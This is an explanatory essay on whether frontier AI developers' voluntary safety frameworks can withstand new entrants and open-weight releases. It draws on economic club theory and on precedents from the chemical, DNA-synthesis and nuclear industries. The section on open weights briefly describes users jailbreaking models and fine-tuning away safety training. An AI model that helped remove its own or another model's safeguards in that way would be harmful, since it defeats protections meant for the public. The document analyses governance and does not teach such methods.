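# Can voluntary safety rules among frontier AI developers survive new entrants and open-weight models?

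## Voluntary safety rules, new entrants and open weights

A frontier AI developer is a company whose general-purpose models are among the most capable of their time. The best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Since 2023, these three and other companies have adopted safety rules that no law required at the time. They test new models for dangerous abilities, guard them against theft, and in most cases promise to hold a model back if the safeguards are not ready. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) compared six ways of governing AI, including the oversight of sentencing software in American courts, and judged the voluntary commitments to have the weakest institutional design. Rost kept them in the sample because they govern the most capable systems in practice.

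Incumbents are the companies that lead the field and made the early safety commitments. An entrant is a developer in any country that reaches or nears the frontier after those rules exist. The rules don't bind entrants that never signed them. If an entrant sells a comparable model without paying for the tests, or publishes one for anyone to download, the incumbents bear a cost that it does not. Other industries have faced versions of this problem for decades, and there is a fair amount of research on which voluntary rules held up.

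### What the rules contain

The central document is the safety framework, a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. METR, a research organisation, introduced the idea in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve companies' frameworks and shows that most are based on capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model would pose a severe risk unless the company acted to reduce it.

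For example, version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which was in force when METR wrote and has since been revised, has a threshold called CBRN-3, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model crosses it when it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it. To test how close Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, was to the threshold, Anthropic looked at how much the model helped novices, how well it could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and how accurately it answered a public set of biology questions. Once a model reaches the threshold, the policy calls for stronger safeguards to prevent outsiders from stealing the model and customers from extracting the dangerous knowledge. Nine of the twelve companies also state conditions for halting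 a release, and eight state conditions for halting development.

The frameworks share this structure, but differences in their wording matter once rivals appear. OpenAI measures a model's help to a novice against the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind measures it against a world without generative AI. Neither baseline changes when a competitor releases a model. Meta's framework asks whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. Read literally, that threshold depends on competitors, because a model is no longer unique once another offers the same help. A careless rival could therefore loosen Meta's threshold even if Meta left its framework unchanged.

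The frameworks are one of several safety arrangements, most of them only a few years old. In July 2023 seven companies gave the White House voluntary commitments, and that month Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for work on safety. The first framework came out that September. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish one, and four more joined later. METR counted twelve published frameworks by December 2025, so at least eight of the twenty signatories had not published one a year and a half after the summit. Another White House accord followed in 2026. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

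*Beyond Training* (2026), a study of how to govern AI models once they are in use, classifies the Forum, the company frameworks and the 2023 commitments as self-regulation. None of them has legal authority to compel compliance. A self-regulatory body can bind its members, but not a provider that stays out, someone who runs a model on their own machines, or someone who retrains a downloaded model.

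### Open weights

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it behaves. With a closed model, the developer or a licensed partner keeps the weights, and users can reach the model only through a service. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone can download, run and modify the model. Releasing the weights falls short of open source in the traditional sense, because the developer often withholds the training data and code. The weights are the component that matters most for safety, as Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) explain in *Beyond the Binary*, a report for the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels.

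Nobody can recall a model's weights once they are released. A developer who discovers a dangerous flaw in a closed model can patch or withdraw it the same day. With an open-weight model, the developer can publish a better version, but people still have the old copies and can keep copying them indefinitely.

The developer also cannot see what happens to those copies, whereas a company that runs its own service can look for suspicious requests and close accounts. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI acknowledges that open-weight models are difficult to monitor after release, so it relies on pre-release safeguards, documentation and warnings to downstream users.

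Users can also alter or remove the safeguards. Some jailbreak the model by finding inputs that get around its refusals. Others fine-tune it, which means training it slightly further on new data and takes little money or effort. Özcan and colleagues cite a study in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training while fine-tuning it for something else, and standard tests often did not detect the change. Licences do not help much. Meta's licence forbade military use of its open-weight models, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used them.

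Safety frameworks therefore work differently for open-weight developers. All twelve companies in METR's comparison include some measures that control how customers use a model, but these do little to restrict a copy that the customer owns. An open-weight developer must rely mostly on testing a model before publication and on deciding not to publish it. Özcan and colleagues object that companies have no common standard, so one company is free to publish, with minimal evaluation, a model that another considers too dangerous to publish. They do not want to forbid open weights, which they credit with wider access and a good deal of research, and they acknowledge that nobody has yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse.

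### Voluntary programmes as clubs

Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash, who study voluntary environmental programmes, treat these programmes as clubs in the economic sense, an approach that fits voluntary AI safety rules reasonably well. Economists call a good rival if one person's use leaves less for others, and excludable if its supplier can keep out people who do not pay. Clean air is neither rival nor excludable, while a club good, such as a toll road without traffic jams, is excludable but not rival.

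In *Green Clubs*, Potoski and Prakash (2013) describe voluntary programmes as asking members to provide a public benefit beyond what the law requires, such as lower pollution. In return, members get a club good, which is the right to use the programme's name. The name lets customers, investors and regulators identify careful firms they want to reward but could not otherwise tell from careless ones. Outsiders have less reason to believe a firm that announces on its own that it is careful, because a firm can change its own policy more easily than a programme's rules. Even if the name is credible, the public may benefit from the cleaner air without rewarding the firms.

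A club's designers must decide how strict to make its standards and its "swords", Potoski and Prakash's term for outside audits, disclosure and sanctions. Strict standards make the club's name worth more but drive some firms away. Adding members helps up to a point by making the name better known, but once every firm belongs, membership no longer distinguishes the leaders.

For an AI developer, the burdens of membership are fairly clear: testing, delayed releases and requests refused by safeguards. The benefits are harder to identify. A bank or a ministry may prefer to buy from a company with a credible framework, which rewards only members. Other benefits also reach developers that stay out. If the programme persuades lawmakers that the industry can police itself, every developer enjoys lighter regulation. Potoski and Prakash call this motive preemption, and concede that several environmental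 programmes were little more than that. If the programme prevents a disaster, every developer escapes the aftermath. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes the reverse case. One developer's carelessness could bring on a new "AI winter", a long collapse of the industry and of public trust in it. Because its competitors would bear most of the harm, a purely self-interested firm will take too little care.

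*Free riding in voluntary environmental programs* (Delmas and Keller, 2005) defines free riding as benefiting from another firm's actions without sharing the costs. This definition is broad enough to include members that cheat, and writers sometimes use it that way. It is clearer to reserve "free riding" for companies that benefit from a programme without joining it, and to use "shirking" for members that break its rules. In these terms, a company that signed the Seoul commitments but never published a framework has shirked, while one that never signed but profits from the trust and light regulation the signatories have earned is a free rider.

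Shirking and free riding need largely different remedies. A programme can deter shirking with inspections and penalties, or help firms that break the rules because they lack the staff or knowledge to keep them. These measures don't work on free riders, which have no membership to lose. A programme can influence free riders only by making membership worth having and withholding its benefits from firms that refuse to join. New entrants can shirk if they join or free ride if they don't, but most of the mechanisms AI companies have built so far are aimed at the companies' own conduct.

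### Four conditions for rules that last

Such arrangements sometimes succeed, although economists long expected them to fail. They modelled the users of a shared fishery or forest as people who would each take too much until little was left, and concluded that an outsider had to impose order. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom collected cases in which this did not happen. *Reformulating the Commons* (Ostrom 2000) describes one of the better ones, a study by Wai Fung Lam of 150 irrigation systems in Nepal. The systems that farmers governed themselves did better than the government's in physical condition, water supply and harvests, although the farmers often built with mud, trees and stones while the government had modern engineering.

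Gunningham and Rees (1997) made a similar case for companies in *Industry self-regulation*. They argued that self-regulation can be effective and efficient "at least in some contexts", and that economists had largely ignored it because they look at individuals rather than groups. Those contexts are hard to identify. Four conditions come up in the literature, with very different degrees of support. All four should be applied to AI companies with caution, because these companies share a reputation and a risk of disaster, which are harder to measure than the canal water that rice farmers share.

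Homogeneity is how alike the firms are in costs, business model, risk and legal setting. Similar firms can agree on a rule because it costs each of them about the same, whereas small firms in a mixed industry suspect that it will burden them most. In the Australian Treasury's *Industry environ. and market circumstances*, a government taskforce also reports its consultant's view that when products are alike, one firm's mishap is more likely to hurt the others' sales, which gives them all a motive to prevent it.

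Researchers disagree about this condition more than about any other. Ostrom calls heterogeneity "a highly contested variable". Potoski and Prakash, and King and Lenox in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, follow the economist Mancur Olson in pointing out that differences can even help, because a firm with an unusual amount to lose may sustain a programme while others contribute nothing. King and Lenox give the chemical company Du Pont as an example. Ostrom focuses on whether people share an understanding of the problem and the rules. Her remarks on newcomers seem relevant to AI. New settlers in a region may simply learn the established group's rules, but they are also "frequently highly disruptive" when they quarrel over what the rules mean and raise the cost of enforcing them.

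There is little support for the idea that self-regulation works better in a mature industry, meaning one whose membership, technology and accepted practice are settled. Only the Australian Treasury taskforce explicitly names maturity as a condition. It reasons that established firms have more resources and commitment, and that a shakeout will already have removed the rogue traders. It gives the example of telecommunications, then recently deregulated, where a consumer group complained that a growing number of small companies took no part in self-regulation and left their customers with little redress. But the taskforce says only that a mature industry "may be" better at self-regulation, and it allows that a new industry might set up a scheme precisely to win its customers' confidence. Ostrom doesn't list maturity as a condition, although several of her conditions suggest something similar.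 She finds that self-government is easier when the shared resource behaves predictably, when people can easily tell what state it is in, and when they expect to depend on it for a long time.

Excludability is whether a programme can keep its benefits from firms that do not join or do not comply. It follows from the idea of a club, because if outsiders get the reward anyway, members take on obligations for no added benefit. Potoski and Prakash build their theory on it, and a checklist that the Australian Treasury taskforce adopted from the government's regulation office includes "low scope for the benefits being shared with non-participants". Ostrom's nearest equivalent is a clear boundary around the resource and the group with rights to it, so that members can recognise outsiders and act against them, though this is easier with a canal than with public trust in AI.

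Monitoring means that peers or outsiders check whether members keep the rules. Ostrom writes that without it "few systems are able to survive very long at all". One cheat among honest members usually gains a good deal, the others notice, and cheating spreads until the rules become too expensive to enforce. The first penalty can be light as long as people see that someone has noticed. King and Lenox, who studied the American chemical industry's programme, conclude that self-regulation is difficult to maintain without explicit sanctions, because poor performers join to hide among better firms and members adopt the outward form of the rules without making the effort. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* also treats sanctions as the most important condition for an effective programme. Sociologists have answered that shame, shared norms and the exchange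 of good practice can keep firms in line without formal punishment, which Potoski and Prakash regard as an open empirical question. Both approaches require someone to know which firms are breaking the rules.

### Necessary, or only helpful

None of the works that discuss these conditions individually uses exactly these four as a test. The Australian taskforce comes closest, but it lists them among a dozen other factors, such as an active trade association and a competitive market. The four are a composite, and failing one of them does not settle whether voluntary rules can survive. Monitoring has the best claim to be necessary, or close to it, while homogeneity and maturity only help. A club in Potoski and Prakash's sense cannot recruit without some benefit reserved for members, although a firm with enough at stake may pay for the rules anyway.

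Ostrom gives the reason in a small piece of algebra. Take a user i who is considering a new set of rules. The incentive to change is

D_i = BN_i − BO_i,

the benefit i expects under the new rules minus the benefit under the old ones. Against this stand three costs: C1, the effort of devising and agreeing the rules; C2, the short-term cost of changing one's practice; and C3, the long-term cost of monitoring and upkeep. The change is worthwhile for i only if

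D_i > C1_i + C2_i + C3_i.

New rules become feasible when this holds for every member of some coalition large enough to adopt them. Ostrom applies the same reasoning to later decisions about whether to change the rules.

The four conditions matter because they change these quantities. Similar firms spend less on reaching agreement, and C3 stays low when cheating is easy to spot. Ostrom notes that a group badly placed on several conditions can still succeed if its members expect very large gains. If customers leave for a new entrant that ignores the rules, BN falls for every developer that keeps them, and a developer whose net benefit was barely positive may no longer gain from doing so. However, the coalition needs only enough firms to make the rules work, rather than every firm in the industry. The number required for frontier AI cannot be worked out from the formula.

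Another objection is that the stakes are too high for voluntary rules. The Australian Treasury taskforce found self-regulation most effective where there is no high risk of serious or widespread harm, and the checklist it used recommends self-regulation only where a failure would have small consequences. If a rule meant to stop novices from building biological weapons failed, the harm could be both serious and widespread. Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, nonetheless take encouragement from aviation and nuclear power, where lives depend on safety and industry consortia did much to improve it. But the nuclear industry's safety body could turn to a federal regulator with the power to close plants. King and Lenox report that the body twice gave the regulator its own assessment of a member, and that in one case the regulator ordered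 a shutdown.

People hold three broad views on whether the AI rules can survive. One is that the rules will unravel, because each outside competitor makes them harder to keep and gives members a reason to relax them. Another is that the leading developers can maintain the rules on their own, since they have the most to lose from a disaster and do not need everyone else's agreement. The third is that developers of open-weight models do not endanger the rules, and that any threat comes from elsewhere.

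## The case that voluntary rules unravel when outsiders compete

In the pessimistic view, voluntary safety rules burden the developers that follow them. Each can tolerate the burden if all its serious rivals belong to the programme, because they bear a similar one. But an outsider can release models sooner, answer requests that members refuse and charge less, and it takes some of its customers from the firms that kept the rules.

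Members may then relax their rules without acting in bad faith. A safety team that wants a three-month delay has to explain to management what the delay will achieve when a similar model is already on sale elsewhere. Potoski and Prakash warn that a programme's sponsors can quietly dilute its standards once it has a good reputation, because reputations change slowly. AI developers write their own safety frameworks, so each can do this alone. On this view, the rules are more likely to weaken gradually than to be publicly abandoned.

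### A worked example

Invented numbers make the mechanism easier to follow, though they illustrate the argument and do not estimate anything about real companies. Suppose that restraint costs each member c = 10 in testing, delay and refused business. Each member's restraint gives every firm in the industry b = 3, through public trust and a lower risk of disaster. There are k members and m outsiders, and each outsider takes d = 1 of business from each member. A member's net gain from the programme is then

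kb − c − md,

so the members gain as a group only if kb > c + md. Four members with no outside competition each receive 12 at a cost of 10. One outsider raises the cost to 11, which is still worthwhile, and a second brings the members to break-even. With three outsiders the cost is 13, and every member would be better off if the programme did not exist.

The decision facing a single member is harder. If it leaves while the others stay, it saves c and md and still enjoys the benefits of the others' restraint. It gives up only the b that came from its own. It will therefore stay only if membership brings some private benefit e, such as contracts from customers who insist on a safety framework, and

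e > c + md − b.

The right-hand side is 7 with no outsiders and 10 with three. A club therefore needs a substantial members-only benefit to keep its members even without outside competition, and a larger one when outsiders compete.

A firm that leaves also becomes an outsider. If one of the original four leaves, the other three each receive 9 at a cost of 11, so they have reason to leave too unless e covers the difference. Whether entrants join also matters a great deal. If one of three outsiders joins the four members, each member receives 15 at a cost of 12, and the programme is worthwhile again.

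Outsiders could also reduce b, because a member that withholds a dangerous capability prevents less harm if customers can get it elsewhere. If b falls to 2, four members receive 8 at a cost of 10, and the programme fails even if no member has lost a customer. Open weights could make this worse, because many companies can offer services based on the same downloaded model.

The example makes all firms identical, which favours the pessimists. A firm whose own benefit from restraint exceeded its cost would keep to the rules even if every other member left. An outsider that served different customers might take almost no business from members, so d would be close to zero. Other industries can't provide the right numbers for AI, but they offer evidence on how members behave when they gain little themselves from good conduct.

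### A club without penalties

In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the American industry's trade body, created a safety and environmental programme called Responsible Care. Five years earlier, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent. Industry polls found that most people, except those living within a few miles of a plant, did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so a careful company could do little on its own to restore its reputation.

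Jennifer Nash compared the environmental codes of American trade associations. She finds that, despite the risk of free riding, associations impose these codes in industries that the public considers untrustworthy or inherently unsafe.

All of the association's roughly 180 companies had to adopt Responsible Care, which consisted of ten principles and six codes with over 100 management practices. King and Lenox point out that the codes specified the procedures and staff firms had to have, but not the results they had to achieve. The pollution code called for continuing reductions in waste without specifying their size, and a company could in practice meet it by using less paper in its offices. Each firm assessed its own progress every year and its chief executive signed the assessment, but no outsider had to verify it. The association's policy was to expel persistent offenders, but it had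 expelled nobody, and a board member described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law often limits how far competitors may punish one another.

King and Lenox tested whether the programme worked using a federal register in which factories report their toxic emissions. Their data covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, estimated what a facility of a given size and line of business would normally emit, and scored each facility by how far its emissions departed from that estimate.

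The firms that joined were larger, better known and more dependent on chemicals than the rest, so they had more to lose from the industry's bad reputation. They also polluted more than other firms of their size and type. King and Lenox suggest that membership helped weak performers hide their poor performance and gave them a form of insurance, because after an accident they could argue that they had followed accepted practice. Weak performers also had the most to learn from the other members. King and Lenox concede that members may have only appeared to pollute more because they reported their emissions more fully.

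Once in the programme, members improved more slowly than non-members, by a small margin of roughly a tenth of a standard deviation a year. The gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared firms with themselves before and after joining, a stricter test that depends on the few firms that changed status. They are therefore cautious about saying the programme did harm, but more confident that it did not speed up its members' progress.

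Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) reached a harsher conclusion in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, using a larger sample of 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. They estimate that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent compared with an equivalent plant outside the programme. Pollution across the whole sample was falling by 4 per cent a year, so the increase was equal to about four years of the average decline.

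They paid particular attention to why firms join, because firms that expect trouble cutting pollution may be keener to join, which would make the programme look worse than it is. In an earlier draft, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger explain their solution using Dow Chemical. Local pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey might persuade the company to join Responsible Care, and membership would then cover its plant in Louisiana too. Since the pressure in New Jersey should not directly affect pollution in Louisiana, the Louisiana plant gives a fairer test of what membership does. This reasoning fails if Dow transfers cleaner technology from one plant to the other. The draft used a somewhat different sample and found an increase in pollution only in some versions of the analysis, but members' plants did not do better on average in any version. The evidence that membership brought no benefit is therefore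 stronger than the evidence for exactly how much harm it did.

These studies support only part of the pessimistic argument. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox 2004) lists free riding alongside adverse selection (weak firms joining) and moral hazard (members shirking). Responsible Care seems to have suffered mainly from the last two. Outsiders did not worsen the members' performance, since members kept cutting emissions at about their old pace after 1990, while non-members cut theirs faster than before. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn attention to the firms that stayed out.

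Responsible Care kept its members and its public standing while doing little about pollution. The number of participating firms in King and Lenox's data grew from 130 in 1990 to 160 in 1996, and they found no sign that clean companies were leaving to avoid association with dirty ones. If voluntary AI rules fail in the same way, counting signatories will not reveal the failure.

The programme did better on accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's companion study of 2,963 plants, *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), found that it improved its members' safety. One plausible reason is that an explosion damages the firm's own plant and makes the news, while a slightly higher rate of emissions does neither. Similarly, an AI developer may take more care to prevent a disaster that people could trace to its model than to prevent a small increase in a risk that all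 developers share.

The industry eventually accepted some of the criticism. When the findings attracted attention in 2002, its representative replied that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme included outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* records that in 2005 Responsible Care made independent certification compulsory for every participant. The unfavourable pollution results therefore cover the period before this reform.

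### A club with outside audits

The International Organization for Standardization launched ISO 14001, an environmental management standard, in 1996. To be certified, a facility must review its environmental practices, make someone responsible for them and have a plan for correcting problems. In the standard's early years, setting up the system and having it audited cost from $25,000 to more than $100,000 per facility. Like Responsible Care, ISO 14001 prescribes management procedures rather than pollution levels. Unlike Responsible Care, it has outside audits, which the organisation strongly encourages, and it requires certified facilities to pass a new audit every year.

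*Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) examined 3,709 American facilities subject to the Clean Air Act, 151 of which were certified by the end of 2001. The study measured how much of 2000 and 2001 each facility spent in violation of air pollution rules. It controlled for the facility's record in 1995 and 1996, before most firms could adopt the standard, and for the characteristics that made it likely to join. Certification reduced the time out of compliance by about 25 days a year. The benefit was somewhat smaller for facilities that already had perfect records, which suggests that the programme did more than attract firms that were already complying.

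Most of the estimated effect comes from the statistical adjustment for who chose to join. Before that adjustment, certified facilities were out of compliance 11.4 per cent of the time and the others 12.5 per cent. *Covenants with weak swords*, a second study by the same researchers, makes the finding more credible because it looks at pollution itself. Among more than 3,000 facilities, those with certification cut their emissions more than those without.

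The audits may explain the difference between the two programmes. Managers and regulators told Potoski and Prakash that the audits discouraged deliberate cheating, but the two researchers call this a conjecture and say they have no direct evidence of why the standard works. The programmes also differed in who ran them and what sort of firms joined. ISO 14001 had little power to punish. A facility did not have to show better compliance to keep its certificate, and Potoski and Prakash found no mechanism for sanctioning members that broke the rules. If the audits were responsible, inspection had an effect even with weak penalties.

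The standard also had a members-only benefit that Responsible Care lacked. Ford required its suppliers to get certified, and regulators saw the certificate as a sign of serious intent. This pressure crossed borders. In their later review, Potoski and Prakash describe evidence that when many firms in an importing country adopt ISO 14001, firms in the countries that export to it tend to adopt it too. Foreign competitors that might have undercut the members had a commercial reason to join them. In the worked example, they would move from m to k because their customers had raised e.

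Potoski and Prakash do not claim that the standard would work without government. Their study measured how well certified facilities obeyed binding air pollution law. Wang, Huang and colleagues point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the commitments AI companies made in 2023 created no mechanism for monitoring whether companies kept them. In that respect, the commitments looked more like the early Responsible Care than like the standard Potoski and Prakash studied.

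King and Lenox suggest that sanctions may have to come from "informed outsiders", who could be regulators, independent certifiers, or journalists and campaigners who publish what firms do. All of them need reliable information, and King and Lenox note that their study would have been almost impossible in an industry with weaker reporting laws. The Criminology Research Council's *Policing pollution*, an Australian study of Responsible Care, considers firms that never join and argues that the majority may follow a code voluntarily only if someone imposes it on the free-riding minority.

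### Screening orders for DNA

Makers of synthetic DNA face a problem closer to that of AI developers. Customers send them a genetic sequence and receive the DNA by post, so someone could try to order parts of a dangerous virus. In 2009 several leading suppliers founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed to screen orders. Members compare each requested gene with a database of dangerous pathogens and toxins, check the customer's identity, and have an expert review anything suspicious. By the usual estimate, members account for about 80 per cent of the world's commercial gene synthesis capacity.

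Some suppliers outside the consortium screen their orders, but the consortium cannot compel the others to do so, and a supplier that skips screening can be cheaper and faster. Screening also becomes a larger share of a member's costs as DNA gets cheaper, because the experts' time does not get cheaper with it. Benchtop synthesisers pose a problem similar to open weights, since a laboratory that owns one can make short pieces of DNA without ordering them from anyone.

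The consortium has nevertheless lasted well over a decade, which is evidence against the idea that cheaper outsiders quickly destroy a safety club. One likely reason is that screening costs little compared with delaying a major product, and members turn away few legitimate customers, so both c and d in the worked example would be low. But the consortium can survive without preventing harm, because a supplier in the remaining 20 per cent can still fill a dangerous order, however careful the other 80 per cent are.

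Governments responded first with advice and later with purchasing power. The United States published voluntary screening guidance in 2010, and Britain issued its own in 2024. That year the White House also adopted a framework requiring federally funded researchers to buy from suppliers that screened. Access to those customers would have been a benefit reserved for suppliers that screened, including foreign ones. In May 2025 a new administration ordered officials to revise or replace the framework. A benefit that depends on government purchasing can disappear with a change of government, although the consortium itself did not depend on that benefit.

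### Adding competitors to a race

The club example treats lost business as a steady cost. Some people who expect AI to become extremely powerful worry more about a race in which being first is worth almost any risk. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents a simple mathematical model of such a race.

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, and each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete precautions. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − h, where h is the hostility between teams. At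 h = 0 a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and at h = 1 it values it no more than a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues calculate the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices at which no team can do better by changing its own choice alone. In the simplest case nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. Suppose a team reduces its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth sh more to it than losing. The reduction also adds ε to the risk of disaster, but only if the team would have won anyway, which has probability 1/n. The gain and the loss balance when

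sh/μ = 1/n, or s = μ/(hn).

If this is more than 1, the teams take complete precautions. An additional competitor reduces the chance that a team will win and suffer the consequences of its own shortcut, but doesn't change what the team gains from the shortcut, so every team takes less care. With μ = 2 and h = 1, two teams take complete precautions and there is no risk. Four teams choose s = 0.5, which gives a 50 per cent risk of disaster, and a fifth team raises the risk to 60 per cent.

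Extra teams also increase the danger when every team knows the others' capabilities. The leader then takes fewer precautions when its lead over the second team is smaller, and with more teams, that lead is likely to be smaller. This version probably fits frontier AI best, because developers publish test results and sell access to their models, although they keep some models private.

Adding teams can instead lower the risk of disaster when each team knows only its own capability. Weak teams then take most of the risks, and they are less likely to win against many competitors. For example, with h = 0.5 and μ = 6, so that capability matters much more than cutting corners, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from about 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent. With μ = 1, the same change raises it from about 56 to 72 per cent. The effect of a new entrant therefore depends on both the number of competitors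 and how much speed a developer can gain by neglecting safety.

Several assumptions push the model towards a pessimistic answer. In it, a single race has one winner, whereas AI companies have so far released a succession of AI systems and shared the market. Every precaution slows a team down, and safety work never makes a product more reliable or more attractive to customers. No law, auditor or enforceable agreement restrains the teams, and joining a club brings no reward. The model therefore describes what may happen where voluntary rules are absent or have already failed, but it cannot show that the rules will fail. Armstrong and colleagues propose reducing hostility, merging teams and making agreements that would move the teams away from the equilibrium.

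The model is also too optimistic in assuming that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, which makes a team that finishes second harmless however careless it has been. In practice, a developer that reaches a dangerous capability a year after the leaders could still release its AI without safeguards, and if it publishes the weights, the leaders' earlier precautions will not protect anyone from the copies.

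## The case that the leading developers can hold the rules by themselves

A voluntary programme needs only enough members to make its rules work, and few companies can afford to build a frontier model. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* puts OpenAI's 2024 research and development spending at over $5 billion, about one and a half times its revenue. According to its executive director, Meserole (2026), the Frontier Model Forum has six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Six companies can negotiate with one another, and notice who is cutting corners, far more easily than the roughly 180 in the chemical industry's programme could.

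A latecomer may save much of that money by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Ghaffary and Eastland (2026) report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google share information through the Forum to stop Chinese competitors from doing this. The three companies might also work together to defend their safety rules, although they have less financial reason to, since keeping the rules costs them some of the income that their lead brings in.

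Two closely matched companies can race as recklessly as ten, so having only a few leading developers doesn't guarantee restraint. People who trust the leaders have to explain why each one would be careful without being forced to. They argue that a careful company attracts staff and customers, and that one developer's disaster would damage all the others.

### Competition for staff and customers

The best-known argument about staff and customers is the "Race to the Top", which Anthropic's chief executive describes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). When candidates join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. He says that once a few have done this, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect, and competitors can copy safety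 techniques that Anthropic publishes.

In the previous section's worked example, such recruits and customers raise e, the private benefit of keeping the rules. A rival can adopt a safety practice without signing an agreement, even if its only aim is to win back recruits.

The evidence for it is thin. Amodei is describing Anthropic's own success from memory and has an obvious interest in the conclusion. The spread of safety frameworks since 2023 is consistent with his account, but the Seoul signatories had promised governments they would publish one, so recruitment can't explain all of the spread.

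The market may also reward some kinds of safety more than others. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that competition already pushes developers to fix frequent, visible faults. A chatbot that invents facts annoys users, so the company that fixes the problem will win business. But customers can't see the benefit of a precaution against a catastrophe that may never happen, and a start-up under pressure to raise revenue has little reason to pay for one. The article cites reports that leading companies have rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities or run them only after release.

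Recruits may partly fill this gap, since AI researchers can judge better than most customers whether a company takes catastrophic risks seriously. But their influence depends on companies competing for the same people, and a developer in another country that hires from a different pool may never lose a candidate over safety. Amodei also admits that a company has more influence on its rivals when it leads, but that staying ahead speeds up the whole field.

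### When one firm's accident hurts the others

Outsiders who can't tell careful firms from careless ones tend to judge them together. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), Barnett and King describe such firms as sharing a "reputation commons", which one of them can spoil for all. They cite earlier research on product recalls. When a drug company recalled a product, the shares of 50 rival firms fell by 1 per cent. When Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more than the company that made them.

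Barnett and King tested the idea on the American chemical industry and its Responsible Care programme. They searched news archives for accidents at chemical plants and refineries between 1980 and 2000 and kept 92 that had injured or killed someone. For each accident they measured how far the share prices of other firms with chemical operations departed from their expected values over five days. Their sample contained 735 firms.

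The firm that had the accident lost about 1 per cent on average. Other firms in the same line of business lost an average of about 0.3 per cent per accident before the Bhopal disaster of 1984, about 1.1 per cent between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care in 1989, and a negligible amount after that.

The timing suggests that the disaster linked the firms' fortunes and that the programme weakened the link. Barnett and King checked whether fading memories of Bhopal could explain the pattern, and found that the time since the disaster did not. Still, they only compare one industry with itself over time, and their models account for only 1 to 2 per cent of the variation in share prices. They take no position on whether losses of this size led the firms to act, but they think fear of a much larger accident was part of the reason.

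Two of their other results count against the idea that a shared reputation will produce good conduct. First, the programme reduced the harm that accidents at members' plants did to other firms, but non-members benefited as much as members. A company could therefore free ride, getting the protection without joining.

Second, the programme seems to have worked largely through communication. Members gave thousands of plant tours, briefed local officials and paid for advertising, and after an accident the trade association coordinated a quick response. Barnett and King think an accident frightened people less if they already understood the plant. As the previous section described, members did little about pollution in these years, though their accident record improved. A shared reputation gives firms a motive to reassure the public, which they can do with or without making the industry safer.

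### The nuclear industry after Three Mile Island

The strongest precedent is American nuclear power. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Nearly thirty years later, Barnett and King wrote that regulators had not approved a new nuclear plant since. The owners of other plants saw the danger at once. "Each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee," Walter McCarthy, the head of Detroit Edison, told his fellow chief executives. The remark gave the political scientist Joseph Rees the title of his book, *Hostages of Each Other*, which describes the industry's self-regulation after the accident as a surprising success.

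In December 1979 the owners founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which Taylor and Wolak (2012) describe in *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk*. INPO sends teams to each plant to examine what the staff know and how they perform, the condition of equipment, the quality of procedures and the effectiveness of managers. By 2010 it had carried out more than 1,200 of these reviews, an average of over 16 per plant. It also trains staff and shares lessons from accidents and near misses.

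INPO put pressure on companies mainly through their chief executives' opinions of one another. Once a year its president gathered the executives and showed them every company's latest rating by name. Executives whose companies were rated one came first and received praise and a plaque. Those with twos were pleased, those with threes sat quietly, and those with fours and fives had to listen to a frank discussion of their problems. One executive called this "management by embarrassment". Taylor and Wolak judge that the method was very effective at getting the owners of the worst plants to improve.

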